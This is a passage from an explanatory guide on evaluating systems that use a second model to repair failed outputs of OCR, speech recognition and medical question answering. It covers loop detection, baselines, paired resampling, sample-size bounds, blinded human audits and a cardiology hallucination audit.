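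A broken format is often a sign of a repetition loop. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) reports that when small models extracted information from clinical notes, 218 of the 221 outputs that the software couldn't read were endless repetitions.

But lenient reading can also recover real content. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a set of recruitment tasks, the model MiniMax-M3 wrote valid JSON in only 298 of 872 responses. A simple text search found exactly one verdict in every response, and 611 were right.

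Scoring software can give a respectable score to outputs that contain no answer. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) describes a test on credit decisions in which 200 outputs from a DeepSeek model named no choice. The software filled in its default answer, "good", for 199 of them, and the model scored 66% because "good" is also the most common right answer. Running the scoring software on empty outputs is a quick way to find this kind of error.

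### Tracing an average gain to individual pages

*RaV-IDP* (2026) describes a document-processing system that rates the fidelity of each extracted table and sends tables below a threshold to GPT-4.1. Of 194 failed tables, 74 (38.1%) were above the threshold afterwards, yet the average rating rose by only 0.005. The average alone doesn't show these recoveries, but its small rise means that either the recovered tables gained very little or other tables lost about as much as the recovered ones gained. The system also used the same rating to detect failures and count recoveries, so some of the 74 tables may still be wrong.

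In *Typhoon OCR 2*, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) show how to split an average gain into its parts. They trained models to read Thai, English and Chinese documents, then retrained them with a method that gave no reward for answers that ran to the token limit. They changed the upstream model instead of using a second model, but the same calculation works for any comparison of outputs before and after a repair.

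They counted a page as failed if it looped or if its edit distance from the correct text was at least 0.5, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. They then sorted the pages by whether they had failed before and after retraining. If group $g$ has $n_g$ pages whose average error changes from $e_g$ to $e'_g$, and the average for all $N$ pages changes from $E$ to $E'$, the group's share of the gain is

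$$\frac{n_g\,(e_g-e'_g)}{N\,(E-E')}.$$

The table gives results for two model sizes. The page counts aren't whole numbers because they are averages over four pairs of runs.

| Pages | 2B model: pages | 2B model: average error | 2B model: share of gain | 0.8B model: pages | 0.8B model: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed only before (recovered) | 13.8 | 0.734 → 0.132 | 84% | 10.5 | 155% |
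| Failed both times | 16.8 | 0.870 → 0.810 | 10% | 22.5 | 26% |
| Failed only afterwards (new failures) | 1.3 | 0.111 → 0.894 | −10% | 6.5 | −92% |
| Never failed | 285.3 | 0.069 → 0.064 | 17% | 276.8 | 11% |

With the larger model, about 14 of 317 pages account for 84% of the reduction in error. The smaller model also recovered many pages, but new failures cancelled more than half of that benefit.

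Some pages change groups by chance. A page that fails in half of its runs will sometimes look recovered and sometimes look like a new failure, even if the model has not changed. The number of new failures gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The larger model had about ten recovered pages for each new failure, so chance probably explains little of its gain. For the smaller model, the ratio was less than two to one.

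A count of loops would have missed most of the recoveries, because only 5.5 of the larger model's 13.8 recovered pages had looped before. On one page from a Thai textbook, the model originally wrote only the page number. After retraining, it transcribed the page almost perfectly.

### Deleting the repeats and trying again

Deleting repeats with a rule takes less computation than running a second model. *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition* (2026) tested such rules on several versions of a speech model adapted to impaired speech. The rules reduce repeated words and phrases to a single copy and shorten very long words made of repeated parts. On one collection of recordings, they lowered one version's word error rate from 19.99% to 14.12%, but another's only from 10.97% to 10.90%. On a second collection, they made the unadapted model slightly worse.

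These rules can't supply a word that the recogniser left out. So if a second model lowered the first version's error rate to 14%, evaluators would need to check that it had restored some missing words before concluding that it achieved more than a short script.

The next comparison is with running the upstream model again. In Mishra and colleagues' captioning system, 37 of 55 flagged segments passed after the first retry. If a second model received all 55 and 45 of its transcripts passed, its success rate would be 82%, but a retry alone would have achieved 67%.

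These figures only count segments that had some text and no longer triggered the loop detector. An evaluation needs to measure success by something other than the rule that triggered the repair, preferably by comparing the output with a correct transcript. Nonesung and colleagues partly did this. In training, they penalised answers that reached the token limit, but in evaluation they looked for repeated text.

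Different settings for the upstream model are also worth trying, because a second model would have to do better than they do. When Nonesung and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to an earlier version of their model, the number of looping pages fell from 64 to 56.

### The Urdu handwriting study

Giving the second model only the source is perhaps the most revealing comparison, and Yaqoob and colleagues show why. They used 2,465 images of single lines of Urdu handwritten by 336 people. Six systems first read the images without help. Tesseract, a widely used open-source text recogniser, had an average character error rate of 72.2%, compared with 30.8% for UTRNet, a recogniser trained on printed Urdu.

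In the second part, four of the other models acted as correctors. Each received the image together with the text that Tesseract or UTRNet had produced, and had to write the correct line. Let $E_{\text{input}}$ be the error rate of the text that the corrector received, $E_{\text{alone}}$ the corrector's own error rate when it read the image without that text, and $E_{\text{corrected}}$ the error rate of the final output. Yaqoob and colleagues computed two reductions:

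$$\frac{E_{\text{input}}-E_{\text{corrected}}}{E_{\text{input}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{E_{\text{alone}}-E_{\text{corrected}}}{E_{\text{alone}}}.$$

| Corrector | Text it received | Error rate alone | Error rate corrected | Reduction from input | Reduction from own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tesseract | 64.6% | 59.8% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UTRNet | 64.6% | 33.6% | −9.0% | 48.0% |
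| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tesseract | 48.6% | 48.3% | 33.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UTRNet | 48.6% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Tesseract | 17.2% | 16.1% | 77.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | UTRNet | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Tesseract | 26.6% | 25.8% | 64.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | UTRNet | 26.6% | 20.8% | 32.6% | 21.9% |

Gemini seems to have removed 77.6% of Tesseract's errors, but reading the image without Tesseract's text would have reduced them by 76.2%. Supplying the text lowered the error rate by only 6.1% compared with Gemini's own reading. Gemini is a good replacement for Tesseract in this case, but calling it a corrector is misleading because Tesseract's text contributed little to the improvement.

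The second reduction can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL made 48.0% fewer errors with UTRNet's text than without it, but copying that text unchanged would have reduced errors by 52.3%. Qwen2.5-VL therefore made UTRNet's text worse, raising its error rate by 9.0%.

In each row, the smaller of the two reductions is the gain over the better alternative, either keeping the original text or letting the second model start from scratch. By this measure, correction clearly helped only when Gemini and Claude received UTRNet's text. The gains of 17.9% and 21.9% suggest that these two models combined information from the image with UTRNet's text. The other gains are at most 7.4%. For Qwen3-VL with Tesseract's text, the 95% interval runs from −2.1% to 3.3%, so there may have been no gain.

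Yaqoob and colleagues also divided the images by the quality of Tesseract's text. On the 266 images where Tesseract's error rate was at most 50%, the text helped three of the four correctors. Qwen2.5-VL's own error rate fell by 31.7% and Gemini's by 14.0%. On the 350 images where Tesseract's error rate was above 90%, no corrector gained significantly from the text, with estimates from −1.0% to 3.3% and intervals that all include zero. These inputs are the closest to a catastrophic failure, so the result supports giving the second model only the source in such cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the images that Tesseract read badly were probably harder for the correctors too.

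The correctors also introduced failures. When correcting Tesseract's text, Qwen2.5-VL looped in 3.37% of its outputs and Qwen3-VL in 1.42%. Gemini and Claude never looped but occasionally returned nothing. The study excludes Claude's empty outputs from its averages, which makes almost no difference here because there were only three.

Tesseract ran in its default mode for whole pages, although each image contained a single line, so its error rate may be too high. That would exaggerate how much the correctors reduced errors from the input. The correctors' instructions also stated that the text was often wrong, even when it came from UTRNet. This may have made Qwen2.5-VL more likely to change correct text.

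### Taking the source away

If a corrector does as well without the source as with it, the source isn't contributing to the repair. When the failed output also has few clues to the correct text, the corrector may be guessing or may have memorised the test material.

Yaqoob and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-VL on Tesseract's text. Qwen3-VL's error rate was 73.2% with the text alone, slightly above Tesseract's own 72.2%. It was 48.3% with both the text and the image, and 48.6% with the image alone, so the improvement almost certainly came from the image. They tested only one corrector this way, so the others might have got more out of the text.

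Withholding the source usually means changing the instructions too, as Kudryavtsev and colleagues did in their tests with and without audio. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the prompt and replacing the source with another of the same kind, as Jin and colleagues did with medical images. If the second model produces the same "correction" when given the wrong recording, it isn't using the audio.

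### New data and natural failures

Developers adjust a repair's thresholds, prompts and rules until the results look good, so some of the improvement will be specific to the examples they used. The remedy is to finalize every setting, including the detector and the scoring rules, before testing the system on sources not used in development. Lin and Du's page-splitting method passed such a test on 1,175 further pages.

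Another of Lin and Du's findings did not hold on the new pages. The model's reasoning mode lowered the average score by 2.21 points on the first 180 pages, but on 200 of the new pages the average rose by 2.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 5.90. Lin and Du attribute the average harm to the mix of pages in the first sample, which had equal numbers from nine types of document, unlike the full collection. On the new pages, reasoning still helped collapsed pages, hurt healthy ones and left most collapses unrepaired, and re-running only the flagged pages in reasoning mode gained just 0.66 points.

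The detector also has to stay the same throughout a comparison. In the first part of the Urdu study, a loop was a phrase of one to four words that occurred at least three times in a row. In the second part, it was a phrase of two to four words that occurred at least three times anywhere in the output. Qwen2.5-VL's loop rate was 1.66% in the first part and 3.37% in the second, but Yaqoob and colleagues warn against comparing these figures. Part of the increase could come from the looser rule.

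Natural failures are rare. Adding noise to recordings or blurring pages can create artificial ones, but a model may do far better on these than on real ones. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), researchers re-rendered clean documents as low-resolution grey images with a stamp across each page, to match the scans in a real test. Tesseract failed on them much as it did on the real scans, and the share of questions answered correctly from its text fell from 82.5% to 24.4%. But a vision-language model that read the images directly answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on the artificial scans and only 17.6% on the real ones. The two sets of questions came from different documents, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

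Artificial failures are useful for finding bugs and comparing early versions of a system, but the final test should use natural failures. It should also include a second upstream model, because different models fail in different ways. A corrector tuned to remove the "thanks for watching" that Whisper tends to write over silence may do nothing for a recogniser that hallucinates other phrases. Lin and Du tried their method on three models and had each detect its own failures, which is closer to real use than repairing the same set of bad pages three times.

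### Counting changes in both directions

When Qwen2.5-VL was used to correct UTRNet's text, the error rate fell for 997 images, rose for 1,027, and stayed the same for 441. Reporting only the improvements, which covered 40.4% of the images, would make the corrector look useful.

The size of the changes matters too. A difference of 30 among 2,024 changed images could easily be chance, but the increase in the average error rate is unlikely to be, because its 95% interval runs from 7.2% to 11.1%. The harmful changes must therefore have been larger on average than the helpful ones.

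For speech, Kudryavtsev and colleagues split every change in the word error rate into three parts. Let $N$ be the number of words in the correct transcript. If the corrector repairs $R$ of these words, damages $D$ and changes the number of surplus words by $\Delta I$, the error rate changes by

$$\Delta\text{WER}=\frac{D-R+\Delta I}{N}.$$

A corrector that only deletes a loop has $R=D=0$ and a large negative $\Delta I$. The word error rate falls, but the split shows that the corrector restored no words. The split can also reveal repairs that do not show in the total. On medical dictation, surplus words cancelled the gain from Gemini's repairs.

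To find out how much of a gain could be chance, Yaqoob and colleagues used paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap:

1. For each image, record the error before and after correction, and keep the two figures together.
2. Draw 2,465 images at random from the 2,465 in the test. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the average change for this new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

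Keeping the pairs together makes the interval narrower. If $A$ is the error before correction and $B$ the error afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

A difficult image tends to have a high error rate both before and after correction, so the two error rates usually have a positive covariance. Comparing their averages as if they came from different images would ignore this covariance and might hide a real gain.

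The method assumes that the images are independent. In the Urdu study, the 2,465 images contain only 837 different sentences, and many share a writer. Resampling whole sentences or writers would account for this, but the researchers didn't do it for the correctors. If they had, the interval for Claude's 3.1% gain with Tesseract's text, which runs from 0.4% to 6.1%, might have included zero. Lin and Du resampled whole documents because pages from the same document tend to fail together.

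If outputs count simply as right or wrong, there is a shortcut. The net gain is the number of fixed outputs minus the number of damaged ones, and its standard deviation is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{fixed}+\text{damaged}}.$$

Suppose that one corrector fixes 40 of 1,000 outputs and damages 10, while another fixes 430 and damages 400. Both have a net gain of 30, so readers need both counts to tell them apart. The 95% interval for the first corrector's net gain is about 16 to 44, so the gain is almost certainly real. For the second, it is about −26 to 86, so that corrector may be doing more harm than good.

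Results can also vary from run to run. Across four runs, the smaller of Nonesung and colleagues' retrained models looped on 6 to 11 of 320 pages per run. Comparing single runs could therefore show the number of looping pages falling by nearly half when the model had not improved. Nonesung and colleagues resampled both pages and runs, and found that retraining raised the larger model's score by 2.3 points (interval 0.9 to 3.8). The smaller model gained 1.3 points, but its interval, −0.6 to 3.1, includes zero.

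### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose an evaluator checks 3,000 outputs and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of finding none among $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of 3,000 outputs finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or one in a thousand. A clean test of 100 outputs rules out only rates above 3%. It would probably miss a system that fails once in 500 outputs, which could still produce thousands of bad transcripts a year.

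The limit also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every failure. If a detector did the checking and it catches only a share $c$ of failures, the limit rises to about

$$\frac{3}{cn}.$$

On the first 180 pages, Lin and Du's detector caught 10 of 18 collapses. If a detector with that catch rate flagged nothing in 3,000 outputs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.18%.

Estimating a rescue rate takes many more outputs, because only the failures count toward it. The repair succeeded on 37 of 55 flagged captions, a rate of 67% with a 95% interval from about 54% to 78%. A method with a true rate of 75% might well produce the same result. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 failures. The captioning system flagged 0.61% of its segments, so collecting 100 failures would take roughly 16,000 segments, or about 110 hours of television. Halving the margin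 of error would take four times as many segments.

An evaluator can save work by using a detector to flag likely failures. A rescue rate measured on the flagged outputs applies only to failures the detector can find. The evaluator also needs a random sample of unflagged outputs to estimate how many failures the detector missed.

Measuring the regression rate requires a separate sample of outputs that were correct before the repair. In the earlier example with a 1% failure rate, a corrector that rewrites everything damages as many outputs as it fixes if it damages about 0.91% of the good ones. If an evaluator finds no damage in about 330 good outputs, the damage rate is probably below 0.91%. If one output is damaged, the sample has to grow to about 520, with no further damage, to support the same conclusion.

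## Auditing repaired outputs by hand

Reading repaired outputs against their sources can reveal errors that a score misses. Kudryavtsev and colleagues point out that Gemini changed "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin", the wrong drug, but their count of repaired, damaged and surplus words doesn't reflect this because the word was wrong before and after. The same count can also reward trivial changes. Of the 182 surplus words in Gemini's drafts of medical dictation, 77 were halves of compounds such as "post operative", which is a single word in the reference transcript. Joining the halves counts as a repair, although nobody would have misunderstood them as separate words.

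Automatic checks of content have similar gaps. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested tools that rewrite machine-written text to sound human. Its checker looked for the original numbers, names and quotations in the new version. One tool turned "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before". The checker passed the change because it found the number 2 elsewhere, in "a second ride".

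For *KLEAR* (2026), a collection of Korean test questions, annotators read 301 questions that had passed every automatic check and found defects in 49. Revision under human guidance fixed 35 of these. Of the other 14, eight failed because the revision had introduced a new fault. An auditor therefore has to reread the whole repaired text, not just the part that was wrong.

Checking a repaired output against its source matters as much as reading it. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, used language models to correct transcripts of medieval English court records. One corrected record had a word error rate of only about 6.3%, but a dispute over a single bullock had become a dispute over goods. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, describe a second model that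 changed the accurate Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". Without the original page, this would look like a good correction in a Spanish text.

### Wrong names in fluent text

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compares traditional text recognisers with vision-language models on 175 images of documents dating from Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). Human rights investigators use such documents as evidence, so a wrong name can do harm. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on some pages.

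The researchers then compared the transcripts with the images. They found that vision-language models had replaced the names of some people and countries with those of others, mostly where the text was clearly legible. In lists of names, some models added people who weren't listed. The sentences remained fluent, so someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an error.

Errors in key facts barely affect the character error rate. Changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" takes three character edits, which adds 0.15 percentage points on a page with 2,000 characters. Gardella and colleagues therefore suggest scoring names, dates, identifiers and other key facts separately.

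One region of a document contained no readable text. The models had instructions to mark such passages as illegible, but most wrote plausible words instead. These words differed between models, so comparing two transcripts could help an auditor find such passages.

The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common they are. It also tested models that transcribe pages from scratch rather than correct existing text. But a second model that reads page images could make the same substitutions.

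### Why a few examples prove little

Developers often present a repair system with a few before-and-after pairs. These show that the system can make a good repair, but even a harmful corrector can usually produce a few good pairs, as Qwen2.5-VL could have done in the Urdu handwriting study. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the problem by deliberately making a worthless method look good with results from 20 hand-picked datasets.

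Outsiders usually can't tell whether someone cherry-picked the examples. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations of what would have changed a model's decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. A lender could hide that gender affected the decision by choosing explanations that don't mention it. Even auditors with full access to the procedure could find this hard to detect, because there were so many valid explanations to choose from. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than relying on later detection. For repaired outputs, this means choosing cases by a random rule before anyone reads them.

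Checking a handful of random pairs of original and repaired text isn't enough, because a few large failures can outweigh many small improvements. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) scored each system on its average error and on the share of passages it improved minus the share it made worse. On French texts, one system had a difference of 0.595, so it improved far more passages than it harmed. Five random pairs from this system would probably look good, even though its average error was 1.85%, compared with 1.76% for the uncorrected text.

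### Drawing and judging the sample

The following procedure works for transcripts, translations and chatbot answers:

1. Write down what counts as an error, including whether the text has to match the source or only be true.
2. Divide the outputs into those the second model changed, those the detector flagged but the second model left alone, and those the detector accepted.
3. Draw cases at random from each group and fix the list before anyone reads them.
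4. Remove the labels, mix the texts and show each one alone with its source. Include both the original and the repaired version of each changed output.
5. Compare every name, number, date and negation with the source, and look for missing content.
6. Have a second person judge at least some of the texts independently.
7. Match the originals with their repaired versions and assign each case an outcome.

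The definition of an error can greatly change an audit's result. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 300 answers by another model. It flagged 144 of the 147 answers that a human annotator had accepted when told to judge faithfulness to a short reference answer, but only 40 of them when told to judge factual correctness. For historical documents, auditors also need a rule for whether correcting a spelling mistake in the original counts as an error.

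*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models handle misleading context, chose its sample in advance. It drew 150 items from several groups using a recorded random seed, so others can reproduce the selection. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automatic program repair, divided the outputs into nine groups by task and model and sampled enough from each for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

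For *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), one of the researchers read only 59 edited texts that had passed automatic checks. All 59 were valid, but up to 4.95% of such texts could still be invalid.

Auditors may want to read a larger share of a small group, such as the repaired outputs. They then have to weight the results. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of all outputs and has an error rate of $\hat p_g$ in the sample, the overall estimate is

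$$\hat p=\sum_g W_g\,\hat p_g.$$

Hiding the labels matters because people tend to agree with a machine's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers used these labels to score the model, its F1 score for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

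Experts are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. (Hiding the labels can't disguise everything. A reader who sees a page of loops will guess that it is the original.)

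Two readers can agree often simply because most texts are fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

On a chance-corrected measure of agreement between annotators, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.81 on 300 answers. A much lower value may mean that the annotation rules are too vague.

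The table uses the fictional lighthouse that opened in 1881 and was designed by Ada Holm to illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Wrong content now matches the source | 1871 becomes 1881 |
| Weakened | The claim is no longer wrong but is less informative | 1871 becomes "in the nineteenth century" |
| Damaged | Right content has become wrong | Ada Holm becomes Adam Holt |
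| Kept | The second model left the content unchanged | 1871 or Ada Holm stays |
| Unresolved | The content changed but is still wrong | 1871 becomes 1878 |

Each case also needs a note on whether the original was right. The label "kept" isn't enough, because it covers both the correct "Ada Holm" and the incorrect "1871". Cosmetic repairs belong under "unresolved" if the required content is still missing. Weakened claims should be counted separately from corrected ones, because combining them would reward a second model for being vague.

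### An audit of medical answers

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid audited a verify-and-revise system. They prepared 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Of these, 100 described individual patients from published case reports, and 60 asked about facts such as treatment thresholds.

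GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory, in six or seven sentences. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the claims in each answer with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times on all 160 questions, for a total of 1,920 runs.

The verifier's first check flagged 606 claims. Many were the same claim in different runs, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct cases, which happens to equal the number of questions. They then audited every flagged claim by hand.

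| Finding | Flagged claims | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| False alarm: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

Only 44.7–50.6% of the verifier's flags were true hallucinations, depending on the search method, so trusting the verifier would have roughly doubled the hallucination count.

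This result depends on the human labels. One of the researchers, a practising clinician, confirmed the 59 hallucinations after moving three other candidates to a different category. The false alarms did not get the same confirmation. GPT-5.4, used as a second verifier on the flagged claims, also refuted 113 of the 235 that the audit had labelled false alarms. If it was right about all of them, about 66% of the flags were true hallucinations. But GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it isn't an independent authority. The two verifiers' kappa was only 0.505 on a set of 906 claims, including 300 that the first verifier had accepted.

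A single run caught 35.6–41.2% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71–80%. Some of the misses may not be verifier errors, because the runs appear to have started from newly written answers that may not have contained the same hallucination. However, the 59 cases include only hallucinations that the verifier flagged at least once. If it missed others in every run, it caught a smaller share of all hallucinations than these percentages.

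The next table shows what happened to the hallucinations and the false alarms. For a false alarm, "corrected" means only that the final claim was correct.

| Outcome | True hallucinations (59 cases) | False alarms (75 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Damaged | 4 | 15 |
| Kept | 1 | 12 |
| Unresolved | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system fully corrected 64% of the hallucinations. But of the 75 correct claims that the verifier refuted by mistake, 15 became wrong and 17 became weaker. After a false alarm, the rewriting model receives an instruction to fix a correct claim. If it follows the instruction, it may replace a correct threshold with a wrong one or make the claim so vague that the verifier no longer refutes it.

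The system stopped early when the verifier no longer refuted any claim. Depending on the search method, 85.2–95.1% of the correction loops ended this way. The resulting answers weren't necessarily correct, because the verifier also passes claims that have become too vague to refute and claims whose errors it misses.

The final answers contained 76 claims that the verifier still refuted. The audit found that 27 of these had never been wrong and 49 were errors. Of the 49, 26 were hallucinations that the system had failed to resolve, and 17 (35%) were errors that correction had introduced. Three came from other versions of the guidelines, and three were other new errors. The count excludes any errors that correction introduced and the verifier accepted.

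### What the 1.7% error rate leaves out

The 49 errors occurred in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, so Masimov and colleagues report that the system reduced the share of answers with genuine errors to 1.7%. This figure covers only claims that the verifier still refuted, so it leaves out any errors that the verifier accepted.

To estimate how many there were, the researchers took 300 claims that the verifier had accepted in its first check. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. The clinician then reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the others. Weighting the two groups gives an error rate of

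$$\frac{289}{300}\cdot\frac{2}{89}+\frac{11}{300}\cdot\frac{3}{11}\approx3.2\%.$$

(The paper warns that ignoring the weights would overstate the rate about threefold, but its own figures give 5%, which is about 1.6 times as high.)

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 may be wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 95 to 963, because the estimate is based on only five errors and one clinician's judgment. All five wrong claims were close to correct. Two answers gave the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another presented a class IIa recommendation as class I, which is stronger.

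If all 452 errors reached the final answers, each in a different answer, about 24% of the answers would contain an error not counted in the 1.7%. The true share is probably lower, since some answers may contain several errors and later rewriting may have removed a few, but it could easily be much higher than 1.7%.

Masimov and colleagues also write that the system reduced hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude". They compare 284 hallucinated claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%, or a factor of nearly six.

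This still leaves out the accepted errors. If correction did not change them, adding the estimated 452 to both totals gives a drop from 736 to 501, or 32%. The low end of the interval gives a 62% reduction, and the high end gives 19%. The system removed many errors, but its effect on the total is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

In the blind review, the clinician found errors in 27.3% of the disputed claims but only 2.2% of the others. After reading a random sample to estimate the error rate, an auditor with time left should therefore read accepted claims that a second verifier disputes.

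### A worked audit sheet

The three repairs below are invented examples. The auditor listened to each recording and judged the original and repaired texts separately, without knowing which was which. The outcomes and error rates were added later.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | "The ferry leaves at nine. Bring your own lunch." | "The clinic is closed on Monday. Call Doctor Lund instead." | "Take fifteen drops after meals, not before." |
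| Text before repair | "The ferry leaves at nine." (three times) | "The clinic is closed on Monday." (five times) | "Take fifteen drops after meal, not before." |
| Auditor's finding | Surplus repeats, second sentence missing | Surplus repeats, second sentence missing | Dose and timing right, one letter missing |
| Text after repair | "The ferry leaves at nine. Bring your own lunch." | "The clinic is closed on Monday." | "Take fifty drops after meals, not before." |
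| Auditor's finding | Complete and correct | Second sentence missing | Wrong dose |
| Word error rate | 111% → 0% | 240% → 40% | 14% → 14% |
| Outcome | Corrected | Unresolved | Damaged |
| Type of repair | Real | Cosmetic | Harmful |

The word error rate fell most in the second case, although the repair restored none of the missing words. In the third case, the second model fixed a harmless error but introduced a dangerous one, so the rate stayed the same. Across all three recordings, the word error rate fell from 135% to 19%, but only the ferry passengers received the whole message.

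After the audit, the auditor should send the clinic recording to another recogniser, without giving it the faulty text, and leave a visible gap in the transcript until someone recovers the second sentence. The auditor should restore the original dosage instruction, with "meal" changed to "meals". Since the second model changed a correct number, the auditor should also check the numbers in its other repairs.
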